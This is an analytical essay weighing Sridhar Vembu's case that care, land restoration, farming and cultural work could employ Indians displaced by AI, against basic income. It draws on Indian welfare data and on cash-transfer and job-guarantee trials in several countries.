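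Women and girls spend almost as long on unpaid work at home as men and boys spend in employment. The division is changing slowly. Among women aged 15 to 59 who did housework, daily time spent on it fell from 315 minutes in 2019 to 305 in 2024.

Vembu is right that there is plenty of work to do. Men and women spend, on average, half an hour a day on unpaid care. Across roughly 1.3 billion people, that is 650 million hours a day, equal to about 80 million people working eight-hour days. People spend more than four times as long on housework, which includes the home-cooked meals Vembu mentions.

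But families already get this care free. If two neighbours each paid the other ₹15,000 a month to look after their children, both would have jobs but neither would have any more money. Their incomes would rise only if somebody else paid them. If the state paid ₹15,000 a month for each of 80 million care jobs, it would spend ₹14.4 trillion a year, over four-fifths of the cost of giving every Indian ₹1,000 a month. Most of the money would go to women who already do this work. They have a good claim to it, but paying them would do little for an office worker who had lost a job to AI.

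### Village health and childcare workers

The state already pays about 3.4 million people, nearly all of them women, to provide care. Anganwadi workers and helpers run village centres that feed and teach children under six. Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) visit homes to arrange vaccinations and help pregnant women and new mothers. In Delhi, each ASHA usually covers about 2,000 people, according to The Pioneer's *Monthly incentive for ASHA workers hiked to Rs 6,000* (2026).

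NKTV's *Honorarium of Anganwadi Workers at main-AWCs enhanced from Rs.3,000/- to Rs.4,500/-* gives the number of Anganwadi staff at the end of 2023, and NHSRC's *ASHA Update 2023* (2023) gives the number of ASHAs. The figures for central payments come from Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Pays Rs 600 Monthly Top-Up to Anganwadi Workers* and Onmanorama (2025).

| Worker | Number | Central payment per month | Extra central payment |
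|---|---|---|---|
| Anganwadi worker | 1.35 million | ₹4,500 | ₹500 for performance |
| Anganwadi helper | 1.02 million | ₹2,250 | ₹250 for performance |
| ASHA | 1.00 million | ₹3,500 | Set amounts for particular tasks |

State governments can top up these payments by any amount. Jammu and Kashmir gives Anganwadi workers another ₹600. Uttar Pradesh raised their total to ₹12,000 in September 2026, a few months before a state election was due, according to News On AIR's *Uttar Pradesh Government Increases Honorarium of Anganwadi Workers and Helpers* (2026). Delhi doubled its ASHAs' fixed payment to ₹6,000 that month. Organiser's *West Bengal Government hikes ASHA honorarium to Rs 11,250* (2026) reported a rise in West Bengal in July.

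Officially, most of this work is not employment. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (2025) describes ASHAs as "community health volunteers", and the minister responsible for Anganwadi workers calls them "honorary". The central government has not raised the basic Anganwadi payment since October 2018, although prices have risen by more than 40 per cent. In Kerala, which added ₹7,000 a month from its own funds in 2025, ASHAs still protested for higher pay, timely payment and recognition as full-time government employees.

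The pay is low even though the work seems to do a lot of good. NHSRC, the health ministry's technical support body, credits ASHAs with helping to raise the share of births in hospitals and clinics from 41 per cent in 2005 to 88.6 per cent in 2021. Over roughly the same years, full immunisation of children rose from 43.5 to 83 per cent. ASHAs can't take all the credit, since in 2005 the government also began paying poor women to give birth in hospitals.

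Vembu's view that a society chooses what to pay its teachers and carers fits this case well. Paying all 3.4 million workers ₹15,000 a month would cost about ₹600 billion a year, or 0.15 per cent of GDP. India could afford that now, without any AI. But a pay rise would not create new posts.

### Would people accept a machine?

Vembu expects care to stay human because people will not want robots to do it. The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call jobs of this kind "nostalgic". In a nostalgic job, customers hire a person because they want a human, even though a machine could do the work better and more cheaply. Such jobs survive under three conditions:

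- Customers can tell a human from a machine.
- They still prefer the human when the machine's record is as good or better.
- They have enough income to pay for human services.

Even then, wages could fall below what a person needs to live on if there are too few of these jobs.

Psychological evidence suggests that the preference is real but depends on people knowing whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that people who wrote about their own difficulties felt more "heard" when AI wrote the reply than when a human did, but labelling the reply as AI reduced the effect. Nobody would mistake one of today's robots for a nurse, but a caller might not know whether a telephone counsellor is a human or an AI.

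AI can already provide some of the company that carers give. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The effects were short-term, and a chatbot can't help anyone out of bed. But a widow whose children have moved to Chennai may have nobody else to talk to, so she might use a chatbot even if she would much prefer a human visitor.

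Physical care has been harder to automate. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese nursing home that tried a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a small humanoid robot. Staff had to move, clean and supervise the machines, which added to their work. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers, mainly on flexible contracts.

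Those machines could do only parts of a carer's job, but newer ones may do much more. The Core reports that companies making humanoid robots are aiming at factories first and homes next, and that some say their robots will care for the elderly. *These Indian Workers Are Teaching Robots How to Be Human* (Pereira, 2026) reports that companies pay people in India about ₹250 an hour to wear cameras while they cook and clean, to help train the robots. At that rate, 18 hours of work pays as much as the central government's basic monthly payment to an Anganwadi worker.

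Korinek and Juelfs point out that the cost of a machine caps the wage of anyone doing the same job. Suppose a household robot costs ₹1.8 million and lasts five years, which works out to ₹30,000 a month before electricity and repairs. Nobody would buy one to replace a helper who earns ₹6,000 a month. But if carers earned ₹30,000, as Vembu might wish, families would start comparing the two, and if the robot's price halved, they would do so at ₹15,000. Low pay protects Indian carers from automation for now, but well-paid carers would need customers willing to pay extra for a human.

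Parents of babies would probably still want a human carer, because they care more about safety than price and a robot maker would need years of evidence to reassure them. Vembu's claim is weaker for cooking and cleaning, where many families would happily use a machine that did the work well.

### Nature: soil, water and the job guarantee

India has tried harder to create paid work in restoring land and water than in anything else on Vembu's list. Under the employment guarantee of 2005, rural households applied to their village council for work, and the state government owed them an unemployment allowance if the council found none within 15 days. Villagers dug ponds, built small dams and planted trees.

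The scheme also raised private wages. Clément Imbert and John Papp compared districts that introduced it early with those that introduced it later. In the early districts, dry-season pay for casual private work rose by nearly 5 per cent because employers had to compete with the scheme, although people also did less private work. Most of the gain to the poor came from these higher wages.

A large experiment in Andhra Pradesh had more encouraging results for employment. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a new payment system that the state introduced in randomly chosen areas to improve the scheme. The earnings of households with job cards rose by 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of the increase came from outside the scheme. Private employment also grew. The researchers think that large landowners had been holding wages down, and that workers could refuse bad offers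 once they had a dependable alternative.

A job guarantee might therefore raise the wages of Vembu's farm labourers, which technology exports have not done. But Korinek and Juelfs note that a basic income could push wages up in a similar way.

Evaluations of what the workers built differ. In Maharashtra, Sudha Narayanan and her colleagues surveyed more than 4,100 works and found that 87 per cent existed and functioned. Nine in ten users they interviewed thought the works were at least somewhat useful. But Maharashtra has run such schemes since the 1970s, so it may do better than most states. PIB's *Viksit Bharat* (2025), the central government's explanation of the law that replaced the scheme, is much harsher. It lists works that inspectors could not find, spending that did not match progress, and machines doing jobs meant for people. The government was arguing for its new law, so it had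 a reason to emphasise the failures.

Rinku Murgai, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle calculated that in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, an equal payment to everyone would have reduced poverty more than the job scheme did on the same budget. Workers had given up other earnings to take part, many received less than the official wage, and many who wanted work got none. The scheme could still have been worthwhile if the ponds and roads were valuable enough. Bihar ran it badly, so the result is weaker evidence about a well-run guarantee, but a large new public employer might also be run badly.

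### The new rural job law

Parliament replaced the scheme in December 2025 with the Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin), a law that took effect on 1 July 2026. The sources for the main changes below are Rout's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025) and IANS's *Centre expands rural job scheme* (2026).

| | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
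| Guaranteed days per household | 100 | 125 |
| Who pays the wages | Central government | Central government 60%, state 40% in most states |
| Central spending | Rises with demand for work | Fixed amount for each state |
| Pause for sowing and harvest | None | Up to 60 days a year |
| Permitted types of work | 266 | 375 |

The list of permitted works fits Vembu's proposal well. The largest group has 128 types of work for water security, including repairing canals, reviving old ponds and digging pits that let rain soak into the ground. The list also includes ice stupas, artificial glaciers that store winter water for spring.

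The scheme's funding fits his proposal less well. People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* describes a change from funding whatever work people demand to giving each state a fixed allocation. If people ask for more work than the allocation covers, the state has to pay for the rest alone. A poor state with many unemployed people will then have a strong reason to discourage applications. The government answers that fixed allocations make budgeting predictable and that households keep their legal right to work. Sangeetha G's *VB G RAM G* (2026) reports that the cost to the states will rise fourfold to ₹353 billion, and that a few will have to spend 5 to 24 times as much as before.

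The government puts the total cost of the VB-G RAM G job scheme at ₹1.51 trillion a year. IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026) reports an average wage of ₹283 a day in the first three months. Even if the whole budget went on wages, it would cover 125 days of work at that wage for about 43 million households. IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026) reports that officials have issued 152 million job cards.

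By 24 September the scheme had provided 317 million days of work to about 22 million households, an average of 14 days each, worth around ₹4,000. The period included the sowing season, when states may stop work, so the average should rise. But a household that got all 125 days at ₹283 a day would earn only about ₹2,950 a month.

Machines could already do much of this restoration work, since one excavator can dig a pond faster than fifty people with spades. Restoration provides so many jobs because the government chooses to use people. There may be good reasons for that choice, but the jobs exist to provide an income, which makes them similar to the handouts Vembu dislikes. He could reply that the work also gives the village something useful, such as a pond.

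### Farming and the argument about profit

Farming employs about 275 million Indians, far more than any other paid work on Vembu's list. A government survey put the average farm household's income at ₹10,218 a month in 2018–19. Crops brought in ₹3,798 of that, less than family members earned in wages. Customers pay for most of the food, while governments add subsidies and guarantee the price of some crops. Few people insist on rice harvested by a human, so farming is not a nostalgic job in Korinek and Juelfs's sense.

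On 30 August 2026 Vembu objected to the idea that profit should drive all work. He wrote that markets rest on a "bedrock" of civilisation, spirituality and culture, which markets do not drive. In a passage quoted by Business Today, he said the "dogma" of modern economics is that economics shapes all three. The next day he added that farmers choose their work out of love and leave it reluctantly when they can no longer afford to stay. ThePrint also quoted him as saying that "no one ever becomes a teacher because the money is good". He thought such people would count as irrational in economic models, but that civilisation would collapse without them.

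Mallareddy, who also criticised Zoho's profits, replied in ThePrint that economists can easily model people who care about vocation, family or faith. A doctor, for example, can care about patients and also want a good salary. Economists assume that firms maximise profit because owners usually prefer more money to less, and they do not mean this as moral advice.

Mallareddy also cited surveys of farmers. In a 2003 government survey, 40 per cent said they would take up another career if they could. About ten years later, the research group Lokniti-CSDS found that 72 per cent liked farming, but 61 per cent would leave for a better-paid job in a city and 60 per cent wanted their children to settle in one.

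In these surveys, most farmers like their work, as Vembu says, and most would give it up for more money, as Mallareddy says. Both surveys are old, and the second was about city jobs that AI may make scarcer. If it does, more people will stay on the land, but that would not show that they want to.

Mallareddy proposes that fewer people grow the same amount of food, using better machinery, irrigation and seeds. He notes that farming's share of employment in China has fallen from about half in 2000 to 22 per cent, and that it is near 5 per cent in South Korea. The people who left farming moved to other work. Countries have usually become rich this way, but it depends on the economy creating that other work, and Vembu's argument starts from the fear that it won't.

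Mallareddy's personal criticism is that Vembu has a choice about farming that a labourer in the same village lacks. Vembu can farm between calls to Zoho's American offices and stop whenever he likes. Villagers estimate that he owns more than 400 acres, where many local people work. He may still be right about what makes a good life, but he enjoys village work with an income that doesn't depend on it, which is what supporters of basic income want for everybody.

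Vembu answered the charge of being an "anti-capitalist" before Mallareddy's article appeared. He wrote that he had only said people in business should support noble professions, and that his critics "haven't earned a single rupee of honest profit". The remark about his critics is more an insult than a defence. He has a better defence in his post of 4 August, where he wanted farmers and teachers to be paid well.

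Mallareddy is nonetheless right that describing work as a vocation is risky, because people more easily accept low pay for a job they treat as a moral duty. This has already happened in two of the professions Vembu most wants to honour, since the Indian government pays ASHAs as volunteers and Anganwadi workers as honorary helpers.

### Zoho's offices in the countryside

Vembu's company, Zoho, offers some villagers software jobs without requiring them to move to the city. It opened an office near Tenkasi, in the far south of Tamil Nadu, in 2011. In April 2026 Vembu said Zoho also had an office near Kumbakonam, was building a campus there, and was funding Yali Aerospace, a drone company in nearby Thanjavur. In a post quoted in Business Today's *'It’s time to go back...'* (2026), he wrote that the district had lost so much talent in 40 years that many houses and temples stood abandoned.

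In the replies, readers explained why people had left. Pushpa Sreedhar wrote that her parents' generation had lost farmland and was perhaps the first in the family to study, so they had to look for work elsewhere. Devendra Singh Mahra thought that people now expected a different quality of life and that stopping migration would be extremely difficult.

A rural office can help with this, because its staff spend their salaries locally. But the jobs are in software, so the villages would lose that income if AI took over the work.

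### Culture and scripture

India has no official count of its musicians or priests, and few of them draw a regular salary. Families pay musicians to play at weddings, and temples hire them for festivals. The central government pays some teachers of traditional arts ₹15,000 a month and pays their pupils less. Priests live mainly on offerings. In 2021 Tamil Nadu began paying ₹1,000 a month to priests at about 13,000 poor temples that hold one service a day.

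MoSPI found that Indians spent 159 minutes a day on culture, leisure, media and sport in 2024, up from 143 in 2019, but this includes watching television and looking at a phone. If villagers spend the extra quarter of an hour on videos, they create no work for a local singer and may go to fewer concerts.

Recorded music has been replacing local musicians for a century, and AI will probably speed this up. When the streaming company Deezer played songs to 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025, 97 per cent could not tell which ones AI had made. Recordings therefore don't meet Korinek and Juelfs's first condition. Live performance is safer because the audience can see who is playing, and people enjoy a village festival partly because they know the performers or their families.

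Korinek and Juelfs's longest example is the priest. They imagine a robot with more emotional intelligence than any human priest, perhaps making small mistakes on purpose so that nobody notices it is a robot. But the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) found that people who heard a sermon from a robot at a Taoist temple in Singapore thought the robot less credible than a human preacher and donated less. Vembu therefore has good evidence for his claim in the case of priests.

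But a preference for human priests doesn't create many jobs. A village needs one or two priests, and many Hindu temples choose them by family or caste. The state could not easily pay for more, because India's constitution forbids taxes earmarked for promoting a particular religion. A displaced programmer may find great meaning in years of studying scripture, but will need another source of income meanwhile.

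### Twenty million public jobs

Suppose that the government hired people for the kinds of work that Vembu describes:

20 million jobs × ₹15,000 × 12 months = ₹3.6 trillion a year

That is 0.9 per cent of GDP, about a tenth of central revenue and more than twice the budget of the new rural job scheme. It does not include tools, materials or supervisors. India could probably find the money, though it would have to raise taxes or cut other spending.

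The number of people it would help depends on who counts as needing an income. The table shows what it would cost to employ everyone in several groups at the same wage.

| Group | People | Yearly wages | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHAs and Anganwadi staff | 3.4 million | ₹0.6 trillion | 0.15% |
| The example above | 20 million | ₹3.6 trillion | 0.9% |
| Nine in ten people whose jobs depend on IT, directly or indirectly | 27 million | ₹4.9 trillion | 1.2% |
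| Active workers in the rural job scheme | 109 million | ₹19.6 trillion | 5% |

If AI destroyed nine in ten of the 30 million jobs that the IT industry supports, 20 million public jobs would employ about three-quarters of the people who lost work. They would be much poorer, since even a new IT graduate earns about twice what these jobs would pay. But public jobs on this scale are a serious answer to the particular problem that worries Vembu.

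The government could hardly reserve the jobs for former office workers, though. For 25 days' work a month, ₹15,000 is ₹600 a day, more than double what the rural scheme pays. Most of the scheme's 109 million active workers would want such a job, but there would be enough for fewer than one in five of them. Employing all 109 million would cost more than paying every Indian ₹1,000 a month.

Twenty million jobs would go to about one in thirty workers. Counting their families, perhaps 90 million people, or 6 per cent of the population, would benefit directly. If the same money were paid as a basic income, everyone would get about ₹207 a month, which would reach all those in need but would be too little to live on.

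Korinek and Juelfs would still choose the cash in an economy where machines had made human labour nearly worthless. People who liked working could carry on, they argue, and the state should encourage work only where it has benefits that workers overlook or that go to others. Restoring a pond or vaccinating a child benefits others, so some of Vembu's jobs would qualify. The government could pay for those jobs because they are useful and still give money to people without jobs.

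It could also spread the ₹3.6 trillion more widely by paying less. At the rural scheme's ₹283 a day, the money would fund 42 million full-time jobs instead of 20 million, but each would pay about ₹7,100 a month, less than Uttar Pradesh now gives its Anganwadi workers.

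## Does paid work give people something that cash does not?

Vembu's preference for jobs over cash depends partly on what a job gives people besides money, which he has never fully explained. In a post that Telecom Live's *Zoho CEO Sirdhar Vembu calls for balance in AI growth* dates to 13 November 2024, he wrote about AI that does the work of call centre agents and software developers. He called basic income the "wrong answer", as quoted in Rishihood University's *The Future of Work* (2024), and said that needing it would be a sign that the political economy had failed. He thought people might pay extra for food from small farms that look after the soil, and would not want AI to replace artists at local festivals. In calling basic income a sign of failure, he was criticising a society that cannot offer people work, which implies nothing about how payments affect the people who receive them.

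Republic's *'AI May Pose A Serious Challenge To Our Self-Worth'* (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Vembu praises priests who continue their rites in empty temples and classical musicians who keep rehearsing for tiny audiences. He had already said in his April 2024 post about free goods, *Sridhar Vembu of ZOHO has a unique take on AI growth*, that people without jobs would have more time for family, music and spiritual life.

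By October 2026 Vembu was rejecting "dependency on handouts", in Rediff's words. Someone who objects to dependency may mean that people will stop working, that they will lose their sense of purpose, or that whoever pays them will have power over them. Experiments give little support to the fear that people will stop working, and more to the worry about purpose. The claim about power is harder to test and depends mostly on history and argument.

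### Whether people stop working

Researchers have tested regular cash payments in rich and poor countries. The table shows four of the best-known trials.

| Trial | Payment | Who received it | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh, India, 2011–12 | ₹200 a month per adult, later ₹300, and half as much per child | Everyone in eight villages | More work on own farms and businesses, less casual labour |
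| Kenya, from 2018 | About $22 a month per adult, or a lump sum | Adults in 195 villages | No overall fall, but a move from wages to self-employment |
| United States, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month | 122 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | No fall from about 40 hours a week |

The American trial comes closest to supporting Vembu. OpenResearch, a research organisation that Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month and compared them with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that those who got $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked about nine days less over a year. For each dollar they received, their other income fell by about 12 cents, or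 21 cents counting the rest of the household. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find noticeably better jobs.

This is a real cost, because taxpayers have to replace some of the lost output, but it is far short of people giving up work. In the German trial, the German Institute for Economic Research found no reduction in hours, even though the payment was larger. That sample was small, and nobody in it lived with a partner or children, so it left out many of the people most likely to cut their hours to look after someone.

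In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised 44 villages twelve years of payments, gave 80 villages two years of payments, and gave 71 a lump sum. Another 100 villages received nothing. Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues reported in 2023 that people who got money did less paid work for others but spent more time on their own businesses. Businesses grew most in the villages that received a lump sum or expected twelve years of payments. Poor people often lack the money to buy stock or tools, so a payment can make more work possible.

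Recipients in Madhya Pradesh also moved from casual labour to their own farms and small businesses. In November 2026 Vembu recommended large gains in self-employment, and a small cash payment seems to have produced some here. The evidence is weaker than in Kenya because the pilot covered far fewer villages. The Self Employed Women's Association, a union of poor working women, also ran the pilot and helped evaluate it with Guy Standing, a leading campaigner for basic income. Still, this trial is the most relevant to India's budget, because its final payment of ₹300, about ₹600 at today's prices, is less than the ₹1,000 that India might conceivably afford.

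Supporters often cite two American schemes as well. In *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, Mureithi (2026) presents the experiment in Stockton, California, and Alaska's yearly dividend as evidence that cash does not discourage employment. Stockton paid 125 residents $500 a month for two years. After one year, the share of recipients working full time had risen from 28 to 40 per cent, while the comparison group's share had risen from 32 to 37 per cent. With so few people, chance could explain much of the difference. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend did not reduce total employment, though it slightly increased part-time work. But Alaskans usually get $1,000 to $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

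People might work much less if a large payment lasted for life, whereas a 30-year-old who expects $1,000 a month for only three years would be unwise to abandon a career. Swedish lottery winners keep their money, so their behaviour offers some guidance. Winning had a lasting but modest effect on their earnings. David Cesarini and his colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned roughly 11,000 kronor less each year.

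In the future Vembu describes, it would also matter less if a basic income led people to work less. If ten people apply for every office job, someone who lives on a basic income leaves a job open for somebody else. It would be a bigger problem if nurses or teachers cut their hours, because their work would still need people, and Vembu wants many more people to do it.

### Paid work and cash in a refugee camp

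The best evidence on whether work gives people a sense of purpose comes from a study in a Bangladeshi camp for Rohingya refugees, who fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Bangladesh bars them from formal employment, and only 11 per cent of those in the study had worked in the previous month. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the benefits of having a job from those of being paid.

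Researchers randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups for eight weeks. One group got 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for answering a five-minute survey. Another earned the same amount on average for working three days a week. They walked through their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours each day. The comparison group got only 50 taka for the survey.

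The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control over one's life and a sense of stability into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero, even though the money could at least double what a refugee consumed in a week. Work also reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another). For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence scored 0.26 standard deviations worse than those who had not.

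Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where it is harder to exaggerate to please an interviewer. At the end, the researchers offered them another week of the same work without pay. Those who accepted could instead take a short survey for 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings. In the detailed results, 55 per cent of all the workers turned down the money and worked for nothing, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 66 per cent.

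Hussam and colleagues then looked for the reason. Workers did not spend noticeably less time on other activities, and those who had been most idle did not gain more than the rest. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference either. The clearest change was in how workers ranked their own value to their family. Men ranked themselves higher when they had work and lower when they received only cash, even though the researchers had presented the cash as payment for the surveys. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

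The experiment by Hussam and colleagues is some of the best evidence Vembu could cite that work has a value of its own. It also answers the objection that a job invented to keep people busy cannot give them dignity, because the researchers invented this job. They did, however, tell the workers truthfully that aid organisations wanted to understand life in the camp better. But the refugees lived under unusual restrictions and had few ways to turn money into a useful occupation, whereas a person with a basic income in Chennai could study, start a business or join a temple orchestra. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to other places and other kinds of work.

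The job took only about seven and a half hours a week. Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and colleagues also found in British survey data that people who moved from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less gained about as much in mental health as those who moved into full-time work. If a few hours are enough, a government could divide each full-time public job among five people. The 20 million jobs at ₹15,000 a month would then employ 100 million people, nearly as many as the active workers in India's rural job guarantee. Each would earn only ₹3,000 a month, so most would need another source of income, such as a basic income.

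### The job guarantee in Marienthal

In the 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied what happened in Marienthal, a factory settlement near Vienna, after its textile factory closed. Jahoda later argued that besides a wage, a job gives people a structure to the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, recognition and regular activity.

In October 2020 the public employment service began offering a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) matched the first 62 participants into pairs by age, education, health and similar characteristics, then randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. This let them compare people who already had a job with similar people who were about to get one.

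Participants had up to eight weeks of training, and could then take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise. Much of the work would fit Vembu's list, including gardening, childcare, carpentry and helping older residents. One 60-year-old with several university degrees, who had sent more than 600 applications in three years, got work documenting Marienthal's history with the local museum. Nobody who finished the training refused a job, although they could have kept their benefits if they had.

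Kasy and Lehner combined measures of Jahoda's benefits and of financial strain into an index from 0 to 1. The index was 0.108 higher in the group that started first.

| Part of the index | Improvement | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.199 | Yes |
| Social recognition | 0.138 | Yes |
| Activity | 0.111 | Borderline |
| Social interaction | 0.085 | No |
| Collective purpose | 0.063 | No |
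| Structure to the day | 0.050 | No |

Money trouble accounts for nearly a third of the total improvement. Without it, the other five parts rise by an average of 0.089. The result for collective purpose, the measure closest to Vembu's concern, is small enough to be due to chance. But only about 20 people in each group completed the survey, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The figures also include people in the early group who had not yet started work. Kasy and Lehner estimate that having a job had about twice the effect.

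The improvements were still present in February 2022, at least ten months after both groups had gained access to the jobs. Participants scored 0.130 higher on the index than long-term unemployed people in nearby towns, and 0.132 higher on social status. Only 30 per cent of the people in those towns answered the survey, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomised one.

The trial had no group that received an equal amount of cash, so it cannot show that the jobs themselves caused the improvement. Participants' monthly income rose from about €890 to €1,280. Kasy and Lehner think the extra money is unlikely to explain such large effects, and the Rohingya experiment supports their view. However, this was a 44 per cent increase, and people who escape money worries often feel better about the rest of their lives.

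The trial's results on cost are more encouraging. Public spending per participant was about €388 a month higher until the end of 2022, almost exactly the rise in participants' income. Raising their incomes by the same amount with cash would not have been cheaper. For the same money, the municipality also got a free vegetable garden and help for its older residents. Participants spent 17 per cent more days in unsubsidised jobs than people in the comparison towns, so the guaranteed work did not keep them from taking other jobs.

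### When cash brings respect

Cash does not always make people feel diminished. For *‘Seen’, ‘Respected’ and ‘Empowered’*, Mathur (2026) spent two years studying a basic income pilot in South Indian slums. Recipients told him that they felt more recognised, had stronger relationships and were freer to act. He concluded that how the payment was explained to them mattered a great deal. People who must prove to an official that they are poor are likely to feel ashamed, whereas a payment to everyone in the neighbourhood singles nobody out.

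Mathur relied on interviews and observation, so he cannot say how much better or worse a job would have been. Recipients also had a reason to speak well of people who brought them money. But his work helps explain the unhappy men in the Rohingya camp. Those men received cash as individuals, in a study that might have given a job to the person in the next block. A payment that every citizen receives by right might not have lowered their standing at home.

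Finland came close to testing whether conditions on the money matter. In 2017 and 2018 it gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as their basic unemployment benefit, without requiring them to look for work, and let them keep the money if they found a job. They worked about six days more over a year than the comparison group. In a survey near the end, they rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. Most people did not answer the survey, so the gain is uncertain, but it suggests that dealing with the benefit office may be part of what makes dependence unpleasant.

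These results narrow Vembu's case but don't refute it, because they compare unconditional cash with other benefits or with nothing, while the Rohingya experiment compares it with a job. Basic income could therefore be more dignified than existing welfare and still give people less than work does.

### Who can stop the payments

In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, makes the political argument that Vembu only hints at. She suspects that some technologists support basic income because they think most people have little to contribute. If a government later decides it cannot afford everyone, she writes, it can "cut off the spigot". She argues that a job offers more security because somebody depends on the worker, and that people outside the economy become expendable, "at least in the eyes of tyrants".

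Her suspicion about motives resembles Vembu's complaint that modern man worships intellect, and it is unfair to many supporters of basic income. In 1797, Thomas Paine proposed cash grants for everyone as compensation for the loss of land that had once belonged to all. He thought people had a right to the money as part-owners of the earth, whatever their talents.

Her point about security is stronger, but public jobs depend on the same treasury as cash payments. India's central government has not raised its basic payment to village childcare workers since 2018, and the Marienthal programme ended in March 2024. A government that wants to save money can dismiss forest workers as easily as it can reduce a payment, and perhaps more easily, because a universal payment goes to every voter. After Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016, his successor won office promising to restore it in full.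 The legislature has mostly refused to pay that much, so the dividend's popularity has only partly protected it.

Workers do have one power that people on a basic income lack, because they can withhold their work. Kerala's community health workers protested for much of 2025 and won a rise of ₹1,000 a month. But this power depends on the work being necessary. The government hears the same day if carers stop washing old people, but it can wait or hire an excavator if people stop digging a pond. Bryson's argument therefore supports public jobs in care much better than jobs that exist mainly to provide an income.

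The argument also weakens as AI improves. Rather than pay a basic income, Bryson would raise the minimum wage and improve working conditions so that people can afford to hire one another. But a higher minimum wage doesn't help someone no employer wants to hire. And once machines can do a job adequately, the person doing it has no more power over the government than someone who receives a basic income.

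Supporters of basic income, by contrast, argue that it gives recipients more power. In a 2023 presentation, Kasy and Lehner list as a possible advantage of unconditional support that it strengthens the position of the worst-off when they deal with employers and bureaucracies. A cleaner who receives a basic income can leave an abusive employer without first asking an official for help. In Madhya Pradesh, some families used the payments to reduce debts that tied them to landowners. Since Vembu worries about regions falling into debt to the owners of technology, he should welcome payments that help labourers get out of this kind of debt.

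Cash or work may also make women less dependent on their husbands. Hussam and colleagues found that both made Rohingya women more likely to believe they should have a say in household decisions, and less willing to tolerate violence from a partner. A job guarantee can give women an income too, but the women in the study needed their husbands' permission to take part. It is harder for a husband to refuse an individual payment into his wife's own bank account.

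The choice is therefore between depending on a majority of voters for a basic income and depending on an employer for a wage. Workers avoid depending on an employer only if they have enough other income to quit.

### Cash for artists and carers

Supporters of basic income can use Vembu's own examples to argue against him. Rishihood University, which largely agrees with him, lists caregiving among the things people could do once their basic needs are met. If classical musicians and priests do not work for money, as Vembu believes, a basic income may be all they need to continue.

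Ireland has tested this on artists. In 2022 its government chose 2,000 artists and arts workers at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and paid each €325 a week for three years. They did not have to produce any work and could earn as much as they liked from other sources. About 1,000 unsuccessful applicants served as a comparison group.

The consultancy Alma Economics evaluated the scheme for the government in 2025. It found that recipients earned over €500 a month more from art than they otherwise would have, and about €280 less from other jobs. So they spent more time on art and less on other work, and earned more in total even without counting the payment. Many seem to have lacked only the time to do the work they had trained for, much as poor Kenyans lacked the money to buy stock.

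Alma Economics calculated that each euro of net public spending produced €1.39 in benefits. The benefits totaled a little over €100 million, of which about €80 million was the estimated value of the artists' better mental wellbeing. The value to audiences was much smaller. A taxpayer who cares only about concerts and exhibitions might therefore think the scheme a poor bargain. Vembu could not easily make that objection, because he admires musicians who perform for very small crowds. The Irish government liked the results enough to replace the pilot with a permanent scheme in 2026.

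The Irish payment is unconditional but not universal, because it goes only to people who can show that they already work in the arts. Those people know what they would do with more time. A laid-off software tester without a vocation might respond differently. The American recipients mostly chose more leisure.

There is less evidence on care. In the Baby's First Years trial, American researchers gave 400 poor mothers $333 a month from the birth of a child and gave another 600 mothers $20. Lisa Gennetian and her colleagues found that the larger payment led mothers to spend more money on their babies and somewhat more time reading and playing with them. The mothers' paid work did not fall measurably. So cash can support what Vembu calls nurture when people care for children in their own family.

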